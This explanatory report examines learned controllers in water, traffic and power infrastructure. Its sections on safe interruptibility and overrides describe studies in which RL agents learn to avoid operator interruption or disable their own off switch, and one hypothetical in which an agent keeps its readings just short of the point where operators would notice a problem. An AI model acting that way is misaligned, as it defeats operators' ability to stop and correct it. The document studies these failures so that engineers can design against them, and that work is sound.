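Studies support parts of the argument. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation tended to improve routine performance but make people worse at coping when it failed. The losses were greatest when the automation moved from presenting information to choosing actions, which is what a learned controller does. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced,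 and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterward. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes could explain some of the drop, and it provides little direct evidence about people who operate pumps.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the automatic map or recognising a failed instrument. By analogy, a water operator would probably remember how to turn a valve but might misjudge how far to turn it.

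In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the expected trade-off after failing to find it among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Several researchers who worked on the 2014 analysis replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. The disagreement matters for utilities because most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from simpler laboratory tasks.

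Another reply to Bainbridge is that if automation cuts emergencies from ten a year to one, and each does twice as much damage because the operator is less practised, total damage falls by 80%. This assumes the remaining emergency is no worse than the others. Automation usually removes the easy cases first, so the one left may be a storm or multiple failure that would have challenged an expert.

Bainbridge suggested simulator training and a short period of manual control in each shift. A city can provide manual practice most cheaply by switching the learned controller off on a schedule, as Luo and colleagues did to measure their controller's savings. These sessions should start in calm conditions, but a utility that practises only then will have little idea how its staff would manage in a storm.

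### Learned controllers in the incident record

None of the accounts of the incidents in this section attributes the loss of control to a learned controller. Such cases could have been missed, because most of the accounts come from cybersecurity organisations, which look for attackers. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020), for example, covers only malicious incidents that had been disclosed and documented. It would leave out an incident in which a learned controller chose bad doses without outside interference.

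A poor policy might also never cause anything a utility would call an incident. If a dosing controller clogs membranes a little faster, or a signal controller makes one side road wait too long, the evidence may be in a maintenance log or a complaints file. After the attack on the smaller heat and power plant, CERT Polska urged operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The same practice would help reveal faults in learned controllers.

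Even a complete record with no failures would prove little, because so few learned controllers have run public infrastructure. If serious failures occur at random at a rate of *r* per controller per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* controller-years is

*P*(none) = e^(−*rT*)

Suppose ten controllers had each run for two years without a serious failure, giving *T* = 20 controller-years. If each controller failed seriously once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing no such failures in that time would be e^(−2), or about 14%. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 controller-years without a serious failure, and ruling out a rate of one per century would take about 300. The controllers would also have to stay much the same throughout, because a new release, or a policy that learns in service, makes the earlier years weaker evidence about the next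 one.

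## Interrupting a controller that keeps learning

Unlike a frozen policy, a controller that keeps learning may behave differently after an override, because the override becomes part of the data it learns from. If operators often step in after a certain action, the controller may learn to avoid that action even when it is the right one.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives no reward. Trying to fetch a box therefore yields an average reward of 0.5, less than sorting does. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners shut it down only to keep it dry.

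A dosing agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that whenever it cuts the dose quickly after a storm, a nervous operator takes over and keeps the dose high for the rest of the day. If the reward penalizes chemical costs, the agent learns to cut slowly because an expensive day follows every quick cut, even though the quick cuts may have been correct.

### What safe interruptibility means

Orseau and Armstrong describe an override with three parts:

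- *I*, the initiation function, which signals that an interruption should start, for example because someone has pressed a button
- *π*INT, the interruption policy, which the agent follows while interrupted
- *θ*, the probability that the agent obeys the signal

If *π* is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action *a* is

*θ* × *I* × *π*INT(*a*) + (1 − *θ* × *I*) × *π*(*a*)

When the button is pressed (*I* = 1) and *θ* is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its own policy otherwise.

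The theory allows *θ*, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, to start below 1 because constant interruption could keep the agent from ever trying some actions, but *θ* has to rise towards 1. The schedule *θ* = 1 − *c*/log *t* satisfies the proof, where *t* counts the steps and *c* is a constant no larger than 1. With *c* = 1 and a step every five minutes, the agent would still ignore about 9% of interruptions after a year, and no plant would accept a stop button that fails that often. A smaller *c* reduces this share. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such schedules cover the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. A hand switch at the pump has a *θ* of 1 from the first day, so the proof applies to it only if the agent's data still come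 to include every action in every state.

A policy is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some schedule with *θ* rising to 1 makes this gap shrink to zero:

*V*(best possible policy) − *V*(learned policy)

Interruptions may slow an agent's learning, but they must not change what it eventually learns to do when left alone. *V* is the expected future reward if nobody interrupts again, starting from the situations the interrupted agent has actually reached. The gap between the agent's *V* and the best achievable *V* must shrink to zero as the agent learns. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

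The definition covers what the agent learns, but not whether the plant is safe during the interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition, which requires that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. A hand switch prevents the tampering, but the agent can still learn to avoid the conditions in which people use it.

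### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard RL methods. Each keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from every action in every state. After each step, it moves one entry part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + *γ* × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + *γ* × value of the next action actually taken

The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is 1, *γ* is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and an operator imposes one worth 6. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as it would be without the override. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so Sarsa learns a lower value for the action that led to the override.

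Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to prove that Sarsa can learn to avoid interruption. In state 1, the agent can earn a reward of 0.9 at every step. In state 2, it can earn 1 per step, but an operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.5, staying in state 1 is worth 1.8. Moving to state 2 is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if the agent obeys at least half of them. Sarsa therefore stays in state 1, where the operator cannot interrupt it. Q-learning still learns that state 2 is worth more. A small change to Sarsa fixes the problem by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the operator's, in the update target.

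The proofs for both methods rest on these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, the agent can tell which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The learning rate shrinks over time, but slowly enough for learning to continue.
- The agent's experience includes every action in every state infinitely often, while its own policy gradually stops experimenting.

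The result describes what happens as learning continues indefinitely, so it does not bound how far an override could distort the agent's behaviour in its first year.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could also be made safe. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested one such method, an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and favours those that get the most reward. In a small simulated world where an agent could disable its own off switch, the evolution strategy and ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, but Q-learning and a repaired Sarsa did not.

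An agent that ignores overrides can also ignore damage to itself. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its later actions were random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa drank it because they treated the random actions as one more interruption to ignore. A plant controller of this type might ignore the wear it causes to its own valves.

Langlois and Everitt's analysis also matters for data logging, because Q-learning ignores an override only if its data show the action that was actually carried out. Suppose the agent requests 20 mg/L of coagulant in a storm, an operator manually holds the dose at 40 mg/L, and the water clears. If the log attributes the clear water to a dose of 20 mg/L, the agent learns that 20 is enough. When the hand switch has disconnected the PLC, the true dose has to be determined from a flowmeter or the pump's measured speed.

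### Several learners in one plant

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that agents that are safe separately may not be safe together. In their example, two self-driving cars learn on a narrow road, with rewards for speed and a small penalty for following too closely. Adam, who rides in the front car, often takes over to brake, but never when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car learns to tailgate, because then Adam doesn't slow it down. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he doesn't dare because Bob's car is too close.

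Dynamic safe interruptibility, a definition for systems with several agents, has two requirements. Interruptions must not stop the agents from trying every action in every state. The probability of interruption must also not affect what an agent learns from a step, given the state, the action and the current estimates. Q-learning agents meet both requirements if they observe every agent's actions. Agents that observe only their own actions do not, even in a game with a single state. They can meet the requirements if all agents receive a signal whenever any agent is interrupted and discard that step.

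At Drayton Valley, one agent controls coagulant dosing and another controls backwashing, and the dose affects how quickly the membranes clog. If an operator takes over the dosing, the membranes start to behave differently, and the backwash agent may not be able to detect why. El Mhamdi's result suggests that both agents should get the signal that an operator has taken over. Using one agent for several junctions, as VivaCity did on the Manchester–Salford border, avoids this problem among those junctions.

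### How well the proofs fit a city plant

A water plant's dosing agent meets nearly every condition of Orseau and Armstrong's proof poorly, starting with exploration. One schedule that satisfies the proof has the agent act at random with probability *c*/log *t*. With *c* = 1, that would still mean about 25 random doses a day after a year. Operators instead confine the agent to a narrow range, so it never tries most doses in most river conditions. Bloor and colleagues recommend using historical plant data to reduce the risk and cost of experimenting, but records that lack unusual actions don't satisfy the proof either.

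The agent also cannot determine exactly which state it is in. Janjua and colleagues treat one-off operator interventions at their water plant, such as a shutdown, as unpredictable outside events. The timing of unscheduled maintenance may depend on staffing, which no sensor measures.

These hidden reasons cause problems whether the plant keeps its manual periods in the training data or deletes them. Suppose an operator raises the coagulant dose because a storm is forecast. If the plant keeps the period but the agent has no forecast, the training data will show high doses followed by cloudy water, and the agent may wrongly learn that coagulant makes water cloudier. If engineers delete the period, the remaining data contain fewer storms, and mostly mild ones. El Mhamdi's proof that deletion is harmless requires the chance of an interruption to be unrelated to what happens next, once the state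 and action are known, and this condition fails when the operator acts on a forecast the agent doesn't have.

The learning rate has to shrink so that the estimates converge. This conflicts with the usual reason for learning online, which is that the plant keeps changing. Modern controllers also use neural networks instead of tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues left networks to future work, warning that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the controller into.

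So the theory helps engineers choose a learning target, log the right action and send the right signals. It doesn't certify any working plant.

### Overrides as training data

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes four ways to record a step in which a safety guard replaced the agent's action.

| Method | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The one the agent requested | What the replacement earned |
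| Penalty | The one the agent requested | The same, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | The one carried out | What it earned |
| Both | One record of each kind | With and without the penalty |

The naive method suits algorithms that must learn from actions chosen by their current policy, while the safe-action method suits algorithms such as Q-learning that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. Adding a penalty improved training in simulated tests on a pendulum and a small drone.

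Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, found a larger difference. They trained controllers for a simulated pendulum in two ways, then ran each from 1,000 starting positions. Some controllers learned only from the fallback controller's replacement actions, so they had no record of what they had done wrong. In every run, these controllers made a choice from which the fallback might not have recovered. Controllers penalised for their own bad choices made no such choice in any run.

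In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) found that retraining on the fallback's actions worked about as well as retraining on the learned controller's own proposals. This may not contradict the point above, because they started from a competent controller and also recorded a penalty for the choice that had triggered the switch.

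Penalising an agent for being overridden conflicts with safe interruptibility, because it teaches the agent to avoid overrides. That is reasonable when the override comes from a fixed guard, which acts on a known danger. Penalising human takeovers is riskier, because the agent might learn to keep its readings just short of the point where operators would notice a problem. A plant should therefore label each override with its source, its reason and the action carried out, and exclude human takeovers from any penalty. RLCore says its agent doesn't learn directly from operators' manual decisions, which is consistent with this approach.

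### Drift and rollback

A learning controller can get worse because the plant or a sensor has changed, or because the controller has learned something false. The readings may look similar in all three cases. Without the sensor-cleaning log, for example, a drift alarm could report a freshly cleaned sensor as a change in the river. ODIN's test is more useful here because it compares estimates with an outside reference, laboratory measurements.

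One good or bad day after an update is weak evidence of whether the update helped, because even a direct comparison of two controllers can mislead. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares an RL controller with a rule-based one on a real industrial energy system. The researchers controlled the production mode and the demand for heat, but the system started each run in a different state, which made the totals hard to compare.

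Restoring an earlier policy has received much less attention. Phan's and Damare's designs respond to a failure by retraining the policy further, and neither includes a step for restoring an earlier one. To restore a policy properly, a plant would need to have saved the stored experience and learning settings along with it. Otherwise, the old policy may relearn the same mistake from the same data. The old policy may also be out of date, because the version from February has never dosed this spring's meltwater. Restoring software also doesn't correct water that already has the wrong dose. Under the Singapore Consensus, whoever controls the agent's working environment is responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

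### When the controller may return

Phan and colleagues let the learned controller return if a simulation of the next several steps shows that it wouldn't immediately lose control again. Damare and colleagues use a quicker test. They calculate a safety margin *h*, which is positive while the fallback can still keep the plant safe, and require

*h* ≥ *m* × (change in *h* per step)

where *m* is a chosen number of steps and the change counts as positive in either direction. With *m* = 10 and a margin of 0.5, the controller may return if the margin is changing by 0.04 a step, since 0.4 is less than 0.5. At 0.06 a step it has to wait. A further condition keeps voltages and currents well inside their own limits. Returning too early causes extra switching but no danger, provided the monitor that caught the controller the first time is still working.

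These rules suit cases where the monitor made the switch. If a person took over because of, say, a burst main or a football match, the simulation and the margin don't account for that reason, so the same person, or a colleague who has had a proper handover, should release the controller.

Some policies need care when they regain control, even if they are frozen. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policies keep a running memory of recent observations. During an override, the memory keeps updating while the drone follows a flight path that someone else chose. The drones collided more often after handback. The researchers tested three designs that feed information about the interruption into the policy, and the best one cut those collisions by 74% with no loss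 of performance on uninterrupted flights. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on a dosing or signal controller with memory. Until someone does, it would be sensible to run such a controller open-loop for a while before returning the equipment to its control.

### The fallback ages too

A fallback controller that rarely runs can go out of date without anyone noticing. Damare and colleagues proved their fallback safe separately for each of three arrangements of a small power grid, because the proof depends on which generators and batteries are connected. The learned controllers were also sensitive to the arrangement. One trained for the simplest grid still brought the voltage into range on a more complex one, but its average deviation was 4.7 times as large as on the grid it was trained for.

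A waterworks that replaces a pump or adds a filter has to retune the fallback, recheck the switching rule and retrain the learned controller, even if only the learned controller is in daily use. A fallback also needs regular recalibration, as SCOOT does, and running the system on the fallback on scheduled days would show when recalibration is due.

The state of the fallback matters even more when it serves as the yardstick for the learned controller. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, designed such a scheme for pumps that fill a storage tank. At every step, it requires

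*R*learned ≤ (1 + *λ*) × *R*baseline

*R* is the risk accumulated so far, based on how far the water is from its proper level and how hard the pumps work. *R*baseline is the risk a trusted controller would have accumulated under the same demand. If *λ* is 0.2 and the baseline total is 100, the learned controller may accumulate up to 120. As it nears that limit, the scheme restricts the actions it can take. A larger *λ* leaves more room to save energy and carbon.

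Yang and colleagues prove that averaging the two controllers' outputs with fixed weights can't guarantee the limit for every possible learned policy unless the learned controller's weight is zero. If the baseline has kept the tank almost exactly at its proper level, giving even a small weight to very bad advice is enough to break the limit.

The guarantee holds whatever the learned controller proposes, which makes it attractive for a controller that keeps changing. It requires a mathematically smooth process and risk measure, and a way to work out what the baseline would have done. Working this out is easy for a tank, where the new level is the old level plus inflow minus use. It would be much harder for coagulant, whose effects depend on the river. The guarantee also allows the learned controller to do 20% worse than the baseline, even if the baseline is badly tuned.

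### Frozen, retrained or continuously learning?

| | Frozen | Periodically retrained | Continuously learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | I-24, between releases | Luo's cooling plants, daily | Drayton Valley, according to RLCore |
| What an override can change | The policy's memory, if it has one | The next version | The policy, within minutes |
| What testing before release covers | The policy in use | The policy in use, if engineers test each version | The starting policy and the fixed limits |
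| Going back | Reinstall the last release | Reinstall an earlier version | Needs regular saved copies, with their data |
| Main weakness | Ages as the plant changes | Lags behind sudden changes | Can learn something false while in control |

The case for continuous learning is strongest where conditions change quickly and no good simulator exists. At the plant Janjua and colleagues studied, mountain snow and heavy rain can bring second and third surges of muddy water after the spring thaw, and the team had neither an accurate simulator nor the money to commission one. Even where a model exists, it may be wrong, so *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller on a model of a chemical reactor, then fine-tunes it with data from the real process. If a plant has changed since a policy was tested, freezing that policy isn't necessarily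 the cautious choice.

Any override, dirty sensor or mislabelled hour of data can change a policy that keeps learning after it has been tested. These constant changes are also awkward to document, because safety standards call for fresh verification after a change and EU law has separate provisions for systems that continue to learn.

For most city plants, periodic retraining currently looks better than continuous learning. Engineers can remove or relabel data from periods of manual control, test the new version on recent data, and keep the old version. A utility that wants updates every few minutes should first show that nightly updates perform worse, which Janjua and colleagues did not test. It should then make sure the learning process can't change the limits, the fallback or the off switch.

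## What IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 ask of a learned controller

IEC 61508 deals mainly with equipment failure, and IEC 62443 with people breaking into control systems. Both are standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and both are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. Neither has rules specifically for learned controllers in city plants, but a utility can use IEC 61508 to work out how reliable the protection behind such a controller has to be, and IEC 62443 to decide which people and machines may send it commands or take over from it.

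### From a hazard to a safety function

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on active equipment, such as a trip, responding correctly when something goes wrong. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text, describes the standard's life cycle, which has 16 phases from first concept to decommissioning. The path to a safety function goes roughly like this:

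1. Engineers define the "equipment under control", for example a chlorine dosing system. The computer that runs it from day to day is its control system, and a learned controller normally belongs there.
2. They list the hazardous events that the equipment and its control system could cause, and estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do.
3. They compare this risk with the risk they are prepared to accept. The difference is the risk reduction they need.
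4. They divide the reduction between safety functions and other measures. A safety function brings the equipment to its safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens.
5. They give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), then build, test and maintain it to that level.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one function, such as closing the outlet valve when chlorine exceeds 2.5 mg/L. It covers the sensor, the logic and the valve together, so a SIL 2 certificate for the PLC alone doesn't make the whole function SIL 2.

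Manufacturers use IEC 61508 to develop and certify products. Owners of process plants mostly use the related IEC 61511, which covers building and running a safety instrumented system made from such products. A waterworks has much in common with a process plant, so IEC 61511 is usually the more practical standard for a water utility. The set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of the main part of IEC 61511, with a 2017 amendment.

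### The four levels and one calculation

Lundteigen gives one set of bands for functions that have to act less than once a year on average, as most trips do, and another for functions that have to act more often or all the time.

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
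| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 10 |

Suppose that without a trip, a dosing system would send dangerously overchlorinated water to the town once in 10 years. Each such occasion is a "demand" on the trip. The utility is prepared to accept the event once in 5,000 years, so

highest acceptable probability of failure = tolerable rate ÷ demand rate = 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002

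The trip may fail at most once in 500 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. Specifying only "SIL 2" is not enough, because a trip that fails 9 times in 1,000 demands is also SIL 2 but would let the water through about once in 1,100 years.

The result also depends on maintenance, because a trip can break without anyone noticing until it has to act. For a simple trip with no duplicate parts, the average probability of failure is roughly

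rate of hidden dangerous faults × time between tests ÷ 2

If the sensor, logic and valve together develop such a fault once in 100 years, testing the trip every year gives 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, which is too high. Testing it every 0.4 years (just under five months) gives 0.002. A city that postpones these tests loses some protection, and the operators' screens don't show the loss.

This arithmetic applies to hardware that breaks at random. A software mistake instead causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, which engineers call a systematic failure. IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures mainly by requiring stricter methods of specification, design and testing at higher safety integrity levels.

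Test results can establish a neural network's failure probability inside a trip only if the test cases resemble real demands, which are rare and often strange. A supplier therefore can't claim that a network has a failure probability of 0.002, and so meets SIL 2, just because it gave 99.8% correct answers in testing. Showing a failure probability below 0.002 with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 realistic demands without a failure. At one demand every 10 years, a single plant would need 15,000 years to collect them, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from simulation.

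### When a new policy trips the plant more often

The calculation assumed one demand every 10 years, but the demand rate depends on the controller. Suppose a new policy handles storms badly and causes a demand every two years. The acceptable probability of failure drops to 0.0002 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0004, which is SIL 3. If the utility keeps its old trip, overchlorinated water would get through about once in 1,000 years instead of once in 5,000.

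IEC 61508 limits how far a supplier can argue that its controller is good enough for the utility to manage with a cheaper trip. Unless the control system meets the requirements for safety equipment, engineers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. One demand on the trip in 10 years is therefore close to the best assumption a utility can make about any ordinary controller, learned or not.

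Even that assumption needs support, such as operating experience or a reliability analysis. Learned controllers rarely have the roughly 30 failure-free controller-years needed to rule out a rate of one serious failure every 10 years.

Counting demands is a simple way to check the assumed demand rate. If the true rate were one in 10 years, the chance of two or more demands in any given two years would be under 2%. A second trip so soon after the first is a good reason to return to the fallback controller and redo the calculation.

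### Independence and the credit for safety guards

A safety function protects people from a bad controller only if the two don't fail together. IEC 61508 therefore requires engineers to keep the safety function separate from the control system or treat the whole control system as safety equipment.

To see why, suppose the dosing controller and the trip both read the same chlorine analyser, and 5% of demands on the trip happen because that analyser reads too low. The controller then overdoses the water, and the trip doesn't activate. At 0.1 demands a year, this fault alone lets bad water through at a rate of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years. That is 25 times the tolerable rate, however reliable the trip's logic and valve are.

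Most of the safety guards in the cases so far, such as setpoint limits, run in ordinary control equipment. IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protection of this kind, and only if the fault that caused the demand can't also disable the guard. The utility in the example needs a 500-fold reduction. Even with full credit for a value limit in the PLC, it would still need the trip to supply the remaining 50-fold reduction, which means a failure probability of 0.02 (SIL 1).

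### What a modification sets off

Engineers who change a safety function must return to an earlier phase of the life cycle. Lundteigen notes that even changing a setpoint, or fitting a transmitter with a different measuring range, may mean revising the hazard analysis. According to IEC (2010), the software part of the standard also applies to any organisation that modifies safety software, so a supplier that updates a trip remotely must meet its requirements.

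For software, the work after a change includes:

- an impact analysis, to find out what the change could affect
- verifying the changed module again, and any module it affects
- validating the complete system again, or repeating enough earlier tests to show that the change broke nothing
- recording the new version and the evidence for it

Verification checks a piece of work against its specification, and validation checks the finished system against the safety requirements.

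Conventional programs suit this process because engineers can change one module and leave the others alone. A neural network has no such modules. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reprint of international guidance, notes that adding training data to reduce one risk can affect how the network handles other risks. Retraining a network inside a safety function therefore effectively changes the whole network.

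A learned controller outside the safety function faces lighter requirements. Its owner mainly has to establish whether a new release creates hazards or changes the demand rate on the safety function. The month of live testing and the checklist before each I-24 release would fit this process well. The process would be impractical for an agent that updates itself every five minutes, because it would require more than 100,000 impact analyses a year.

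### Artificial intelligence in the 2010 edition

Experts disagree about whether the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, bans AI. Lundteigen writes that it does not permit AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from a chip maker, says the software part of the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" in a table of software architecture techniques. The entry covers only software that uses AI to correct faults, and it was probably not written with today's neural networks in mind. Engineers may still use such a technique if they justify it and the safety assessor agrees.

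Lundteigen's stronger argument comes from what the standard requires of all safety software. Engineers have to show that the software follows a correct specification, contains no built-in design faults, is simple enough to understand, and behaves predictably. A trained network has no explicit specification, only the examples in its data, and nobody can review its weights line by line. The two readings have much the same result in practice, since few assessors would accept a neural network as the only logic in a SIL 2 trip. Under either reading, a city can still use a learned controller for ordinary control, with a conventional trip as backup.

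This position could change. Lundteigen recalls that in the 1980s many engineers objected to PLCs in safety systems because software was harder to check than wired relays, could contain faults that went unnoticed for years and was too easy to modify. Industry then developed methods for writing and checking safety software, and the first edition of IEC 61508 set them out in 1998. Supporters of AI can reasonably hope that methods for checking it will be developed and standardized in the same way, though the comparison is imperfect because engineers could at least read a PLC program.

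### ISO/IEC TR 5469: where the AI sits

The most detailed guidance so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements. It covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Nearly every case in this reference belongs to the second situation.

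The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One product can contain more than one class. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network itself is more likely class II or III.

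A second scale describes how a system uses the AI. The city examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | City example | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A network that decides when to trip a dosing pump | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make such decisions | A network that looks for wear in the trip's sensor | No |
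| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that derives the trip's logic from data | No |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | A tool that helps design a diagnostic display | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A dosing agent that changes how often the trip has to act | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, with separation and limits that prevent any effect on it | A dosing agent whose limits keep it well away from the trip point | Possible |

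At levels A1 to C, class I technology can follow existing standards, class II needs extra requirements, and class III has no accepted route. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes because safety doesn't depend on the AI.

The last column matters most for a plant like Drayton Valley's. Under this scheme, only a level D system may keep learning in service. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate as its example of level C, and almost any controller with real authority over a process can change how often that process needs its safety functions. A continuously learning agent therefore reaches level D only if its fixed limits are tight and dependable enough to prevent such a change. No public account assigns the Drayton Valley agent a level. Since the table is an example in an advisory document, a utility can depart from it without breaking a rule, but should be able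 to explain why.

### Fallbacks, limits and human supervisors

TR 5469 recommends fallback controllers and limits on actions, much like the Simplex designs and shields that grid researchers have tried. It also describes combining the outputs of several differently built networks by voting, although networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

The report gives three warnings about these designs. If the limits are too tight, the system behaves like the limiter and the AI adds little. Fixed limits on an output are usually unsuitable for a process that responds slowly, because the process can keep moving toward danger after the output has been corrected. The monitor that triggers a switch to the fallback may itself use AI, as Zhang's disagreement score for grid controllers does, but then engineers have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the policy it monitors.

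TR 5469 also warns that human supervisors can add risk as well as reduce it. Its example is a driver who takes over from an autonomous car because it seems needlessly slow, unaware that the road is covered in black ice. A sewer operator could make the same mistake by opening a gate that the controller has closed to save room for a storm. TR 5469 suggests giving the operator a simulator to test choices before acting on them, like the live models in the EPA's sewer guide.

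### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists the text as still in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026.

The new edition will address AI mostly by referring to other documents. BSI, the British standards body, put the 2025 draft out for comment under the same title. That draft applied Part 1 directly to class I software, but to class II software only together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. For class III software, the draft noted only that engineers could still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it.

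Unlike its predecessor, TS 22440 will contain requirements, because it is a technical specification. A joint group from the IEC's functional safety committee and the international AI committee is writing it. Part 1 contains the requirements and is meant for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the project entry from DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*). Part 3 will give examples. Its ISO/IEC catalogue entry (*Artificial intelligence*) lists a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so at least one more vote remains before publication.

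IEC 61508 may therefore refer engineers to TS 22440 before all of it exists. A utility that orders a learned controller in 2027 should state in the contract which edition of IEC 61508 and which draft of TS 22440 it expects the supplier to follow.

### IEC 62443: zones and conduits

IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for plant owners, system builders and product suppliers. Part 3-2 starts by dividing a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. The connections between zones are called conduits, and the owner decides what each one may carry.

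A waterworks with a learned dosing controller might have these zones:

| Zone | Contents | What it accepts from other zones |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The trip's analyser, logic and valve | Nothing in normal operation |
| Control | PLCs and operators' screens | Dose setpoints and a heartbeat from the learned controller, trip status from the safety zone |
| Learned controller | Its computer and stored policy | Plant readings, approved updates |
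| Outside | The supplier's support staff and cloud services | Performance reports |

With this layout, an intruder who takes over the learned controller's computer can send bad setpoints, but has no direct route to the trip or the PLC programs. For a cloud-hosted controller like the one in Manchester, the conduit for commands crosses a public mobile network, so it needs stronger protection.

IEC 62443-3-2 requires the owner to separate safety equipment from everything else, or to treat the whole shared zone as safety-related. If a utility puts the learned controller on the trip's network, the controller's computer, its remote support and every software update fall under the safety zone's stricter rules. The computer that programs the trip belongs in the safety zone too, as the Triton attack showed.

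### Security levels are not integrity levels

The owner gives each zone a target security level from 1 to 4, based on the attacker it should withstand:

1. accidental or casual misuse
2. a deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources and general skills
3. a sophisticated attack, with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems
4. a sophisticated attack, with extensive resources, knowledge of control systems and strong motivation

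The owner then compares the target with what the products can support and what the finished installation achieves. The levels cover seven areas, including logins, permissions, data integrity and recovery, and a zone can have a different target for each.

Unlike SILs, these levels have no failure probabilities attached. The SIL calculation multiplies the demand rate by the chance that the trip happens to be broken when a demand occurs. An attacker can disable the trip first and then cause the overdose, which makes the 0.002 in the example irrelevant. A plant therefore needs both a SIL analysis and a security analysis. BSI's draft of the third edition requires engineers to consider malicious actions in the hazard analysis, but refers them to IEC 62443 for protection against those actions.

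### Keeping intruders out and letting the operator in

Security controls can delay an operator in an emergency. IEC 62443 addresses this by protecting "essential functions", the functions that maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. They include the safety functions, basic control of the process, and the operator's ability to see and command it. Part 3-3, which covers complete control systems, does not allow security measures to harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it.

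| Security measure | Danger in an emergency | Treatment in Part 3-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Locking an account after several wrong passwords | A hurried operator gets locked out | Accounts for essential functions must not lock, even temporarily |
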